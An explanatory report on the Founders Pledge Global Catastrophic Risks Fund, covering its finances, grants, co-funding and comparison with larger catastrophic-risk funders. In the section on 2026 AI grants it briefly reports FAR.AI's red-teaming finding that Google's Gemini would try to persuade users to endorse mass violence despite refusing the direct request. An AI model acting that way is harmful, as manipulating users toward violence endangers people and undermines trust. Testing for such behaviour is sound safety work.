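# The Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund and Other Catastrophic-Risk Funders

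## What is the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, and who are the other funders?

The Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund (GCR Fund) is a charitable fund for work on disasters that could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. Its managers pool gifts from many donors and make grants on nuclear weapons, pandemics, artificial intelligence (AI) and conflict between great powers. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on giving away part of their wealth, opened the fund in 2022. Several funders in the same field give away far more each year.

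### Founders Pledge and its fund

Members of Founders Pledge commit part of what they earn from their companies to charity, and its staff research where the money might do the most good. When it announced the fund, Founders Pledge said it had over 1,700 members, who had given more than $800 million since 2015. It later reported that members had moved over $1.7 billion to charity by the end of 2025, including almost $298 million to the organisation's "high-impact funding opportunities". Catastrophic risk is a small part of this. The GCR Fund's lifetime grants equal a little over 1% of that $298 million, and a single $23 million grant to the nonprofit DEPLOY/US in December 2025 was more than twice what the fund had raised since it opened.

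The fund grew out of research on great-power war and on new military and civilian technologies. It covered war between great powers, nuclear war, AI, catastrophic biological risks, and emerging threats from new technologies. In the launch announcement, Founders Pledge promised special emphasis on international stability, arguing that it shapes several of the biggest risks at once. Founders Pledge already ran the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations and may hold them for decades, and it wanted a companion fund that would spend sooner.

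Founders Pledge pitched the new fund both to longtermists, who think that safeguarding humanity's distant future is among the most important things anyone can do, and to donors who want to prevent mass deaths in their own lifetimes. To the second group, it argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify some of the same grants.

Non-members can donate through the fund's own page or through outside platforms, such as that of Giving What We Can (GWWC), a donor organisation that assesses charity evaluators and grantmakers. According to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*, all of each donation goes to grants, because Founders Pledge covers the management costs from other donations. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder of work on catastrophic risks, and it gave Founders Pledge general support of $1.5 million in 2020, $1 million in 2021 and $2.25 million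 in 2023.

The leadership has changed recently. Christian Ruhl managed the fund in 2024 and co-led it in 2025 and for part of 2026. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, an account of the work in 2025, lists Libbie Prescott as the programme's lead. Neither is on the current team listed in Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*. Matt Lerner, who has headed the organisation's research since July 2021, is now programme lead and works with Sammy Martin, an applied researcher, and Eli Sepulveda, a research assistant.

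Founders Pledge told donors in 2024 that the fund's managers generally review grant decisions every quarter, weighing the money available against the options open to them, and can pay out between reviews when an opportunity is urgent. The managers also practise active grantmaking, which means helping to design a project or find its team instead of only judging applications. The largest grant of 2025, for example, followed Ruhl's research on "right of boom" measures, which limit the damage once deterrence has failed and a nuclear war has begun. Staff worked with Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies to write a proposal on how such a war might be stopped, and the fund paid $400,000 for Lewis's centre and the American Enterprise Institute to carry it out.

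That was one of ten grants in 2025, the smallest of which was about $40,000. Around $930,000, or 55% of the year's total, went to backchannel diplomacy, which means unofficial ("Track II") or semi-official ("Track 1.5") talks between experts and former or current officials of rival states. About $500,000 went to research and journalism, and the remaining $250,000 to building expertise in government and among arms control negotiators.

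### The accounts

The 2025 report has totals for that year and for the fund's whole life. Subtracting one from the other gives the position before 2025.

| Period | Received | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to end of 2024 (by subtraction) | $2,673,337 | $1,896,945 |
| 2025 | $8,252,884 | $1,676,315 |
| All time through 2025 | $10,926,221 | $3,573,260 |

So about three quarters of all the money the fund has ever received arrived in a single year, and the managers granted only a fifth as much as came in. On 3 December 2025 the fund had $7,463,410 available, enough for more than four years of grants at the 2025 rate. Founders Pledge attributes the backlog to strong fundraising late in the year and planned to spend the "vast majority" in the coming quarters. (The balance is about $110,000 higher than receipts minus grants. Founders Pledge puts such differences down to exchange rates and planned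 spending.)

*Reducing global risks*, Founders Pledge's impact page for 2024, reports that the fund had already received $5.1 million and granted $2.1 million. These totals exceed the corresponding ones from Founders Pledge's later report by $2.4 million for receipts but only $0.2 million for grants. Founders Pledge does not reconcile the two sets of numbers in the later report, so any explanation is guesswork. The impact page may have used a later cut-off date, since it mentions support continuing into 2025, and totals that ran into the first months of that year would include new gifts that the managers had not yet spent. It may also have counted gifts when donors promised them. A less likely explanation is that the totals include money members gave directly to projects alongside the fund, which the page also describes, because that money should raise receipts and grants by about the same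 amount. The 2025 figures are safer to use because they come with a dated balance and a list of that year's grants.

Founders Pledge reports $10.8 million in contributions to its whole catastrophic-risk programme in 2025. Roughly $2.5 million of that went to the Patient Philanthropy Fund or straight from members to other organisations. The $10.8 million is easy to confuse with the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund's all-time $10.93 million, but the two figures are similar only by coincidence.

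### The other funders

**Coefficient Giving** was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and its own staff investigate and recommend the grants. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, oversees the work on catastrophic risks. Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Much of this goes to causes unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as global health and farm animal welfare. The letter gives no total for catastrophic risk, but it reports that the technical AI safety team made more than 200 grants totaling $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024 and more than 90 times what the GCR Fund granted in 2025.

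**The Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF)** belongs to Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises major donors and directed over $50 million in 2025. Longview opened the fund to the public in August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund, to support work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Longview's grantmakers choose the recipients. Longview reported that 2,171 donors contributed $1.5 million in 2025 and that the fund made six grants that year. The fund is now closing; it stopped accepting new donations in 2026 and planned a last round of grants for late that year. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* explains that running a public fund across several causes takes sustained attention, and that Longview thinks its advantage lies with major donors.

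Longview Philanthropy also runs the **Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund**. In November 2025 Longview described it as a private fund for donors giving over $100,000, with reports that go only to those donors, but GWWC now lists it on its donation platform. Carl Robichaud, who previously led nuclear grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation, manages it with Matthew Gentzel. According to Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the fund supports applied research, training for future officials, and Track 1.5 and Track II talks, so it overlaps heavily with the GCR Fund's main work. Longview does not publish an annual grant total for it.

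**The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)** calls itself a "virtual fund" because its organisers run the applications and evaluation while outside donors provide the money. The chief donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz joined him in 2026. A changing panel of "recommenders" scores the applications. According to *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, each recommender enters a curve for how useful each further dollar to an applicant would be, and the donor enters similar curves for how far to defer to each recommender. Software combines the two into proposed grants, which the donor can adjust. The 2025 round produced $34.33 million in recommendations, though more than a quarter depended on recipients raising matching money elsewhere. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outside tally, puts about $29 million of the total in AI, $2.6 million in biosecurity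 and under $200,000 in other catastrophic risks. In 2026 the main round alone came to $63.64 million, against a forecast of $14 million to $28 million.

**The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)** no longer takes new money. It was part of EA Funds, a grantmaking programme at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and used donations from the public to fund early and speculative projects, chiefly in AI safety. In August 2026 EA Funds announced that the LTFF was closing after making more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total and about $43,000 each on average. A new Transformative AI Fund, led by Lowe Lundin, replaces it. The new fund starts with about $1 million, and its grants will typically stay below $150,000. It will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where that work overlaps with AI.

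In *Closing the LTFF*, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing managers explains the new name, noting that the others may disagree. The manager argues that the LTFF's track record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people, and that a new team under the old name would start with a reputation it had not yet earned. Founders Pledge kept the GCR Fund's name when its managers changed. If the same reasoning applies there, donors should put less weight on the fund's grants up to 2025 when they estimate how well the present team will spend the balance.

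| Funder | Whose money | Who decides | What it funds | Latest annual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCR Fund | Founders Pledge members and the public | Founders Pledge's fund managers | Great-power conflict, nuclear, AI, biosecurity | $1.68M granted (2025) |
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Good Ventures | Its own staff, with partner donors | Many causes, including AI and biosecurity | Over $1B (2025), of which $157M for technical AI safety |
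| ECF (closing) | The public | Longview's grantmakers | AI, biosecurity, nuclear | $1.5M contributed, six grants (2025) |
| Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund | Mainly larger donors | Robichaud and Gentzel | Nuclear policy research, talks, training | Not public |
| SFF | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | Recommenders and the donors | Mostly AI | $63.64M (2026 main round) |
| LTFF (closing) | The public | Part-time fund managers | Mostly AI, small early projects | No annual figure; just under $35M since 2017 |

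The GCR Fund's yearly grants are close to the ECF's and far below those of SFF and Coefficient Giving. But it held $7.46 million in December 2025, about twice what the ECF had granted in four years. The ECF and the LTFF are both winding down, so any comparison of small public funds from before the summer of 2026 is out of date.

### Terms for comparing funders

Co-funding means that two or more funders agree to pay for the same project. They may split the cost case by case or by a set rule. Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that will distribute much of the LTFF's remaining money, splits the cost of a project that several funders choose in proportion to how much each is giving away. For example, if two funders with $20 million and $5 million to spend both chose a $500,000 project, they would pay $400,000 and $100,000 respectively.

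An advised grant is one that a fund's managers find and assess but an outside donor pays directly. Coefficient Giving generally leaves these grants out of its grants database to avoid taking undue credit (Berger, 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). The database therefore understates Coefficient Giving's influence. A total that includes advised grants, such as the $10.8 million for Founders Pledge's programme, overstates what the fund itself pays.

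Counterfactual impact is the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. If another donor would have funded the project anyway, the difference may be small, however good the project is.

Fungibility is the extent to which one funder's money only frees another funder's money for other uses. Suppose a series of diplomatic talks needs $400,000, and a large funder is ready to pay all of it. If a small fund contributes $100,000, the talks go ahead as they would have anyway, and the large funder has $100,000 left for the next project on its list. In effect, the small fund's donors have funded that next project. If it does 80% as much good per dollar as the talks, their $100,000 does as much good as $80,000 spent on the talks.

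More generally, if a small fund gives an amount G, a fraction f of it replaces money the large funder would have spent, and the freed money does v times as much good per dollar, then:

impact = G × [(1 − f) + f × v]

If the large funder would never have paid, f = 0 and the full $100,000 counts. If f = 0.5 and v = 0.8, the answer is $90,000. The result also depends on the donor's values. A donor who cares only about nuclear war, and whose gift frees money for a cause they consider worthless, should set v at zero. If f = 1, the gift then achieves nothing that donor values.

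Large funders know about this problem. Berger wrote in 2025 that treating partners' money as interchangeable would do the partners a disservice. He added that his organisation did not yet have clear principles for handling the risk, beyond being open with donors about it and about the guardrails in specific cases. None of these funders includes f or v in its accounts, so an outsider has to estimate them from what the large funders have funded in the past and what they decline to fund.

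## What does the fund say it does that larger funders do not?

A gift to a small fund has its full effect only if larger funders would not have funded the work. Founders Pledge has described such gaps several times since 2022. At first it mostly explained what a pooled fund can do that an individual donor cannot. By 2026 it was comparing the fund with the largest foundations and arguing that their money could not do the same work.

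### The claims from 2022 to 2026

In *Introducing the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (2022), Founders Pledge promised at the launch to fill "small funding gaps that fall between the cracks of traditional philanthropy". It also planned to seed new organisations, commit money for several years at a time and respond to short-lived policy windows. It argued that pooling donations would help when a project costs more than one donor can give, when the recipient wants several donors, or when a varied list of supporters would improve the recipient's public standing. The managers of almost any pooled fund could make the same argument. Founders Pledge called its fund a complement to existing efforts and said it was in touch with longtermist grantmakers about possibly sharing the cost of some projects.

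The fund's prospectus apparently contained a fuller comparison. On 26 October 2022 Founders Pledge told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, that the prospectus covered "differences and complementarity with other funds and longtermist funders", but searches in late 2026 found no public copy. The launch text repeats an example from it about protective equipment, which would help in a natural pandemic as well as against an engineered pathogen. Christian Ruhl, then the fund's manager, quoted its passage on balancing existential risks against more tractable ones in a 2023 question-and-answer session, *What's the best elevator pitch for convincing people to give more*. Neither excerpt compares the fund with another funder, and Founders Pledge's later descriptions of the fund's role mention neither SFF nor the LTFF, so how it distinguished itself from those two in 2022 is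 unknown.

Ruhl did criticise other funders in that session, though only in the nuclear field. The MacArthur Foundation, which had been the largest nuclear funder, was leaving the field and taking about 32% of its philanthropic money, which left roughly $30 million to $40 million a year. Ruhl thought the remaining large funders had similar worldviews and so neglected the same issues. Ruhl also said they passed over some cheap opportunities for reasons unrelated to impact.

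In its report on 2025, Founders Pledge extended the claim to the whole field, arguing that many funds cover only AI, only biology or only certain regions, while its own "all-hazards approach" lets it fund projects that fall between them. On its 2026 programme page, it said the largest funders' capital is sometimes "too slow, too politically constrained, or too closely associated with specific actors", and called its own independence "a strategic asset". It did not name those funders or link any grant to any of these reasons, and the same page named Coefficient Giving as a partner in biosecurity.

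### What Open Philanthropy said it could not fund

The largest funder has described its own limits in similar terms. In 2024 Good Ventures, which supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, decided to leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and to stop expanding into new causes by default. Money was only part of the reason. Moskovitz said that even small areas used up limited energy, and Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for grants that would take up Good Ventures' time. Open Philanthropy told other donors to expect the opportunities left to them to look stronger, and called the field's reliance on one funder a structural risk.

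Later that year, Open Philanthropy's AI governance staff explained why some projects suit other donors better. Good Ventures' preferences and restrictions ruled some out, and others were the wrong size or needed money sooner. Some policy groups outside the United States did better with local funders. Others wanted donors without Open Philanthropy's connections to particular grantees and AI companies. Good Ventures had also said it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Open Philanthropy's explanation includes all three of the reasons Founders Pledge gave in 2026.

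Open Philanthropy was already directing other donors' money into these gaps. It was advising more than 20 other philanthropists and had helped move tens of millions of dollars in a year from donors other than Good Ventures to catastrophic-risk groups. It said good projects in right-of-centre AI policy were scarcer than money. A critic disagreed, and guessed that most of the projects Good Ventures would not fund never found another donor. In October 2025 Good Ventures lifted some of its funding restrictions, and would again consider research on the moral status of digital minds and, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy.

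None of this bears directly on great-power diplomacy, the GCR Fund's main work in 2025. The areas people named when Good Ventures narrowed its giving, such as digital minds and invertebrate welfare, have little to do with diplomacy. That change made funding gaps more likely in general, but it is weak evidence of a gap in funding for great-power diplomacy.

Some of the fund's 2025 grants look like attempts to work where politics holds other funders back. Two prominent institutions on the American right, the American Enterprise Institute and the Hoover Institution, each shared in grants that year. Founders Pledge also paid the Institute for Security and Technology to plan US-China talks that would appeal to the current US administration. But large foundations also support such institutions. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) included Hoover in $10 million of exploratory grants, ahead of a $100 million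 initiative on emerging technology and security.

### Projects that Founders Pledge helped to create

The fund has its best claim to supporting work that would otherwise go unfunded when it does active grantmaking, because no larger funder can be about to pay for a project that nobody has proposed yet.

The clearest example is the Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks, a project at the US National Academy of Sciences. Think tanks and peace institutes run many unofficial dialogues with rival powers, but nobody coordinates them, so some topics get several dialogues and others none. Current and former policymakers complained about this to Founders Pledge in 2024. Founders Pledge then designed the Conclave with the Academy, which led to a grant of $429,000. Founders Pledge's *The National Academies’ Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks* describes a twice-yearly forum for organisers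 of dialogues among experts from countries such as the US, China, Russia and India. Founders Pledge says the Conclave had attracted additional funders by 2026, but does not name them.

That sequence is what one would hope to see from a small fund that starts projects. A less favourable reading is that a funder willing to join once the Academy was involved might also have paid for the first year if someone had brought it the plan. In that case, Founders Pledge mainly contributed the idea and the staff time, and its $429,000 mattered less than the size of the grant suggests.

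The $400,000 project on ending a nuclear war grew out of the fund's own research. Founders Pledge describes it as one year of research and policy advocacy. It covers communication between the warring sides, "dead hand" systems that could launch weapons after a country's leaders are dead, and how AI agents might affect negotiation. Founders Pledge argues that far less money goes to planning how to end a nuclear war than to preventing one, but gives no figure. Jeffrey Lewis's employer, the James Martin Center, was well established and could have sought money elsewhere, but it seems less likely to have done so for this project, since the proposal came out of work with the fund's staff.

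### The fund's share of backchannel diplomacy

Here Founders Pledge offers a number that outsiders can check. Founders Pledge estimates that backchannel programmes involving the US receive $1 million to $4 million a year from all philanthropists, and calls itself one of the largest funders. Its six diplomacy grants from 2025 were:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific Forum | $250,000 | New US-China-Russia talks on nuclear weapons and strategy |
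| Center for a New American Security | $250,000 | AI talks among the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| INHR | $200,000 | US-China talks on advanced AI and biosecurity |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Planning for US-China talks on advanced AI |
| Brookings and Hoover | $50,000 | Roundtables and briefings for US officials on US-China AI talks |
| Inter Mediate | About $40,000 | Talks among nuclear experts, including from China and India |
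| **Total** | **About $930,000** | |

The $930,000 is 23% of the whole field's funding if the field receives $4 million, and 93% if it receives $1 million. The true share is probably much closer to 23%, because the lower estimate of the field is hard to believe. It would leave $70,000 for all other American backchannel programmes combined, and Ruhl estimated in 2023 that one new US-China nuclear dialogue would cost about $250,000 a year. The Conclave also makes little sense unless there are many dialogues to coordinate.

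The Center for a New American Security's talks also fit poorly with Founders Pledge's definition of backchannel diplomacy as contact between rival powers, because the talks bring together friendly governments. Without that grant, the total is $680,000, or 17% to 68%. On any of these figures, the fund is a major supporter of a very small field.

It is harder to say whether the field is small because other funders have overlooked it. They may have looked at unofficial talks and judged them poor value, since it is difficult to tell whether a conversation among retired officials changed anything. In 2023, a questioner raised a similar worry with Ruhl, that the path from research to policy to fewer deaths has many steps and a plan can fail at any of them. Ruhl agreed that this was difficult and thought the most promising approach was to compare projects with one another instead of estimating lives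 saved. Ruhl added that high-risk work in global health faces the same problem.

### Breadth and speed

The fund's claim to cover all hazards needs some qualification. Seven of its ten grants in 2025 focused on AI and received about $990,000 of the $1.68 million total. The other three dealt mainly with nuclear weapons. The grants covered biosecurity only where it overlapped with AI. The fund does work across fields, but in 2025 it did so mostly by looking at how AI affects other hazards.

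The fund was not alone in crossing them. In 2024, Longview Philanthropy reported grants from its ECF for US-China dialogues, non-nuclear deterrence and six European civil society groups working on the EU's AI Act, and said that flexibility let it "move swiftly across diverse areas". Founders Pledge describes itself in very similar terms. Its claim to breadth was fairly ordinary in 2024, and is more distinctive in late 2026 only because Longview Philanthropy is closing the ECF and EA Funds has built the LTFF's successor around AI.

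Even more funders promise to act quickly. Longview Philanthropy said that the ECF could act on urgent opportunities "within days". The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of funders, describes a fund called AISTOF that aims to move fast on time-sensitive gaps, and Manifund, a platform that can turn grants around in days. Founders Pledge can cite particular cases, such as the $550,000 that its fund and six of its members gave to Global Shield, a new advocacy organisation, to address what it calls an urgent funding gap. But it publishes no figures for how long its decisions take, so outsiders can't compare its speed with that of Coefficient Giving or any other funder.

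The fund's unspent balance also raises doubt about what a new donation would achieve. In 2023, Ruhl said the area was short of cash rather than talent. By December 2025, the fund itself had enough money for several years of grants, so it was more likely short of staff time or of projects good enough to support. Much of the money arrived late in 2025, so the balance does not show that the fund's managers are slow, and a reserve can help them respond quickly to a crisis.

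The fund's claim to fill small gaps holds up better. Its average grant in 2025 was about $168,000. The *AI safety funder bulletin* credits Coefficient Giving with 226 AI safety grants worth about $400 million in the same year, an average of nearly $1.8 million each. A few very large grants may raise that average, but the two funders clearly work at different scales. There is less evidence that the fund has kept its early promise of multi-year funding, as Founders Pledge does not describe any of the ten grants from 2025 as a multi-year commitment.

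### The AI grants of 2026

In the first half of 2026, the fund moved towards frontier AI, the part of the field with the most money. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth $1.16 million, of which about $965,000 came from the fund and $200,000 from the Founders Pledge community.

| Recipient | Total | From the fund | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
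| FAR.AI | $500,000 | $400,000 | Tests of how readily AI models manipulate people, for the EU AI Office |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 AI and biosecurity organisations |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | $100,000 | A team producing manipulation metrics for the EU AI Office |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | $100,000 | Polling and communications to defend UK AI safety institutions |
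| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | $63,000 | A public dashboard for comparing AI test results |

The fund made its two largest evaluation grants partly because the EU AI Office was due to gain powers to enforce rules on the most advanced AI models on 2 August 2026. According to Founders Pledge, the office had a mandate to police manipulation but lacked the capacity to test for it, and Google was the only major developer that tracked manipulation in its published safety framework. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, had already shown that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused the same request made directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

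This is useful work, but FAR.AI was not short of large supporters. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the group announced commitments made during 2025 by Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others. The $500,000 is under 2% of that total. FAR.AI also planned to use the new money for a technical governance team that would work with AI safety institutes in the UK, US and EU, which sounds close to what Founders Pledge paid for. If FAR.AI could have covered the EU tests from those commitments, Founders Pledge's donors in effect funded whatever FAR.AI did with the money it saved. The earlier donors may have restricted their money to other projects, in which case the tests did need another funder. Founders Pledge does not discuss whether the other commitments could have covered the tests.

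Timing matters for Apart Research too. The fund's web page, Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, dates both EU grants to June. Apart's task force was to run for six months and serve the August deadline. If it was meant to finish by then, it started around February, well before the fund's money arrived.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, also had larger backers. Longview Philanthropy gave it $150,000 through the ECF in 2024, and SFF had earlier recommended about $1.08 million from Tallinn. Even so, the case for a separate funder is stronger here. The fund's grant pays for polling and a newsroom to protect institutions that Founders Pledge considers politically vulnerable. Open Philanthropy had said that most of its AI governance money went to training people and producing basic knowledge, and that local funders are sometimes a better fit for policy groups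 outside the US.

Founders Pledge names no other funders for Future Matters, Apart Research or the EvalEval Coalition. It reports that Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit, took over two international coordination groups from other organisations that could not keep running them. This is some evidence of a gap, but it does not show whether a larger funder had considered funding the groups and declined.

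The fund's grants from October 2026 are closer to its older work. Founders Pledge lists three: $100,000 for dialogues on AI and nuclear risk with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the UN's disarmament research institute, $80,000 to study how a conflict in space could lead to nuclear use, and $70,000 to assess whether an independent centre could track objects in orbit. Such a centre would give governments neutral evidence when an accident in space looks like an attack on their nuclear command systems. Projects like this fit the claim that the fund supports work falling between specialised funds much better than FAR.AI's does. The October grants are also small, totalling $250,000, about a quarter of what the fund put into the five AI projects.

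## Which projects does it pay for with other funders, and how large is its share?

Founders Pledge calls the GCR Fund "a philanthropic co-funding vehicle", mostly meaning that donors pool their gifts inside the fund. It names an outside co-funder for only one of the fund's ten grants from 2025, about $40,000 to Inter Mediate, which was 2.4% of the year's total. Two other grants probably involved outside money. Founders Pledge says the fund's $250,000 for Pacific Forum "contributed towards" launching a new set of talks, and the fund's $100,000 for the Tarbell Center, which supports AI journalism, came with matching funds from an unnamed donor. Together the three grants make up about 23% of what the fund gave that year.

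### The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers

Inter Mediate's grant came through the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of funders that jointly invites applications. Carnegie Corporation of New York, the largest private funder of nuclear security work, organises the group. (The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank that receives some of the grants below, is a separate organisation.) The field was short of money after the MacArthur Foundation left, and philanthropic funding fell by half, according to Longview Philanthropy's *2024 Report*.

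Founders Pledge joined Carnegie Corporation of New York, Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor in a consortium to reduce nuclear dangers. The funders promised up to $10.2 million, of which Carnegie would pay up to $4 million over two years, according to Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025). Carnegie did not break down the remaining $6.2 million, so the size of Founders Pledge's commitment is unknown.

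The consortium's members keep their money separate, although Founders Pledge describes them as pooling resources. According to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*, each funder has full control of its own reviews and grants, and proposals that several members back can attract matching money. Under similar rules in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026), all members read the initial concept notes, interested members take some of them further, and each member that decides to fund a project issues its own grant agreement. An applicant can therefore reach several funders with one proposal, and a fund with a tiny staff sees hundreds of projects it might never have found.

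The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers received nearly 500 applications in its first round. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists 12 awards worth $5.44 million and the members that funded each one, but not how much each member paid. Carnegie's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026), published the same day, lists Carnegie's own contributions. Subtracting these from the award amounts gives what the other members paid.

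| Funder | Awards supported | Amount | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Corporation | 8 | $2,985,000 | 55% |
| Longview, PAX sapiens and unnamed funders | 10, 5 and 10 | About $2.41M together | 44% |
| Founders Pledge | 1 | About $40,000 | 0.7% |

Founders Pledge does not seem to have paid more from another source. Carnegie paid $400,000 of Inter Mediate's $440,000 award, which leaves only the GCR Fund's $40,000. A Founders Pledge member could be among the unnamed funders of the other projects, but the consortium does not list Founders Pledge itself as a funder of any of them.

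Inter Mediate's staff include former diplomats and senior UN officials, and the award pays for work on crisis channels between pairs of nuclear-armed states, such as India and Pakistan or the US and North Korea. It's hard to say what the fund's 9% added. Carnegie alone gave Search for Common Ground $450,000 to build a simulation of nuclear escalation, so it was willing to pay for a whole project. If it would have done the same for Inter Mediate, the fund's contribution only saved Carnegie $40,000. But Carnegie also paid exactly $400,000 towards two other projects that cost more, so it may have settled on that figure and left Inter Mediate to find the rest.

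The GCR Fund's small part in the round is surprising because its balance in December 2025 would have covered the entire round. Much of that money may have arrived after the members had made their choices, and Founders Pledge may have been less impressed by the proposals than Longview Philanthropy was. Still, Longview counted over $68 million in promising proposals, and the members funded only about 8% of them by value, so a lack of fundable nuclear projects looks like a poor explanation for the fund's backlog. Limited staff time or a narrower idea of what to fund would explain it better.

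Some of the awards that Founders Pledge did not join cover subjects the fund pays for elsewhere. New America, a think tank, received $650,000 for research on halting escalation after the first use of a nuclear weapon, which is close to the fund's own $400,000 project on ending a nuclear war. Three awards worth $1.36 million dealt with nuclear risks in space, and the fund made two grants on space conflict and satellite tracking that October. This could be good coordination, since a member who has read the same concept notes as the others can leave a project to them and look for what is missing. The overlap also means these subjects were less neglected than they appear from the fund's grants alone.

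The January announcements also allow a rough estimate of the fund's share of spending on backchannel diplomacy. Carnegie paid $400,000 to Inter Mediate and $350,000 for US-Russia talks run by the National Academy of Sciences, and consortium members gave $487,000 for dialogues on keeping nuclear weapons out of space. The fund's own $930,000 brings the total to about $2.2 million and makes its share 43%. The true share could be higher if recipients spread the other grants over several years, or lower because the list omits dialogues paid for by any other funder. Either way, Carnegie is, like Founders Pledge, a large funder of this work.

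The second call, which offered grants of $50,000 to $1 million, closed on 29 May 2026. Sweden's Global Challenges Foundation has joined as a funder for this round, according to its *GCF joins Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*. Talks between experts are eligible, but the members do not usually prioritise meetings unless applicants specify how these will produce measurable changes in policy or practice. That is a demanding test for backchannel diplomacy, where results are often hard to see. Carnegie Corporation of New York expected decisions in late autumn or winter, and searches in early December 2026 found no awards. If the launch commitments still hold, the original members have about $4.8 million left to give, including $1 million from Carnegie.

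### Pacific Forum's dialogues

Both Founders Pledge and Longview have supported Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute. Pacific Forum ran the only unofficial US-China dialogue devoted to strategic nuclear issues until the US government funding ended in 2019, after which the participants could not meet in person. In 2023 Founders Pledge advised on an urgent grant that let the talks resume. Founders Pledge's summary of that year, *Global catastrophic risks*, does not include the grant's amount or donor.

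Longview's ECF then gave Pacific Forum $50,000 in 2024 for US-China talks. Longview marked the grant with an asterisk, meaning that its partners may also have funded the project. The 2023 estimate for a new US-China nuclear dialogue was $250,000 a year, so the ECF's grant would cover about a fifth of one year. Founders Pledge said in its account of 2024 that it had extended its support into 2025. That year the GCR Fund gave $250,000 for a new dialogue that includes Russia.

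The 2023 and 2024 grants supported talks between two countries, while the 2025 grant helped to start talks among three, so the grants should not be added up as shares of one project. There is also no public evidence that the funders planned the sequence together, and neither Founders Pledge nor Longview mentions the other in its summaries of the grants. They probably knew about each other's support, since few organisations fund this kind of work and both were members of the same consortium by April 2025, but each could easily have decided independently that the institute was worth funding.

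Founders Pledge says it "enabled" the US-China talks to restart, and Longview reports the talks among its own grants. If the talks needed money from both, each funder can fairly say that they depended on its support, but a donor who credits each with the full value of the talks counts that value twice.

### Advised grants and groups of members

In 2023 the fund granted $322,170 itself and advised on another $5.51 million in grants paid by outside donors, about 17 times as much. One of the advised grants helped launch the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which later released a free tool for checking orders of synthetic DNA, so that suppliers can avoid sending dangerous sequences to the wrong people.

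Founders Pledge does not name the donors who gave the $5.51 million or list all the grants. Some of the donors might have found the same projects without help, and others might have given the money to something much less useful. The total is good evidence that donors listened to the fund's staff. It is weaker evidence for giving to the fund, because Founders Pledge pays those staff from other donations and their advice to outside donors does not depend on the fund's balance.

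Founders Pledge has not published a comparable total for 2025. It reports 15 grantees across its catastrophic-risk programme and ten for the fund, so about five organisations probably received money only by other routes.

Some projects combine the fund's money with gifts from Founders Pledge members. The largest known example is $550,000 for Global Shield, which lobbies governments to prepare for catastrophes of every kind. Founders Pledge does not publish the split. If the fund paid its part in 2023, when Founders Pledge says Global Shield got its start, the fund's accounts show that this part was less than $322,170, so members paid at least $228,000, or 41%. The members' share would be higher than that, because the fund also paid for a project at the Center for a New American Security that year.

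Global Shield later held a summit in September 2024 with members of Congress and federal officials on how to carry out a US law on managing catastrophic risk. It also attracted much larger donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $424,000 from Tallinn in its 2024 round, and Open Philanthropy granted $2.32 million, though its listing has no date. If Open Philanthropy's grant came after the launch, Founders Pledge and its members supported a new organisation until a larger funder was ready, as seed funders hope to do. If Open Philanthropy had already committed the money, the funding gap was shorter and less serious than it looked.

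The fund also joined a group of donors in a $300,000 grant to the Carnegie Endowment for work on AI competition between the US and China, and again the split is not public. Founders Pledge began developing the project in December 2024, and the Endowment is not among the fund's ten grantees for 2025, so the fund may have paid its part within weeks. An earlier $160,000 grant let the Endowment's Beijing centre hold its first in-person US-China talks in nearly four years, but that money came only from Founders Pledge members and should not count towards the fund's record.

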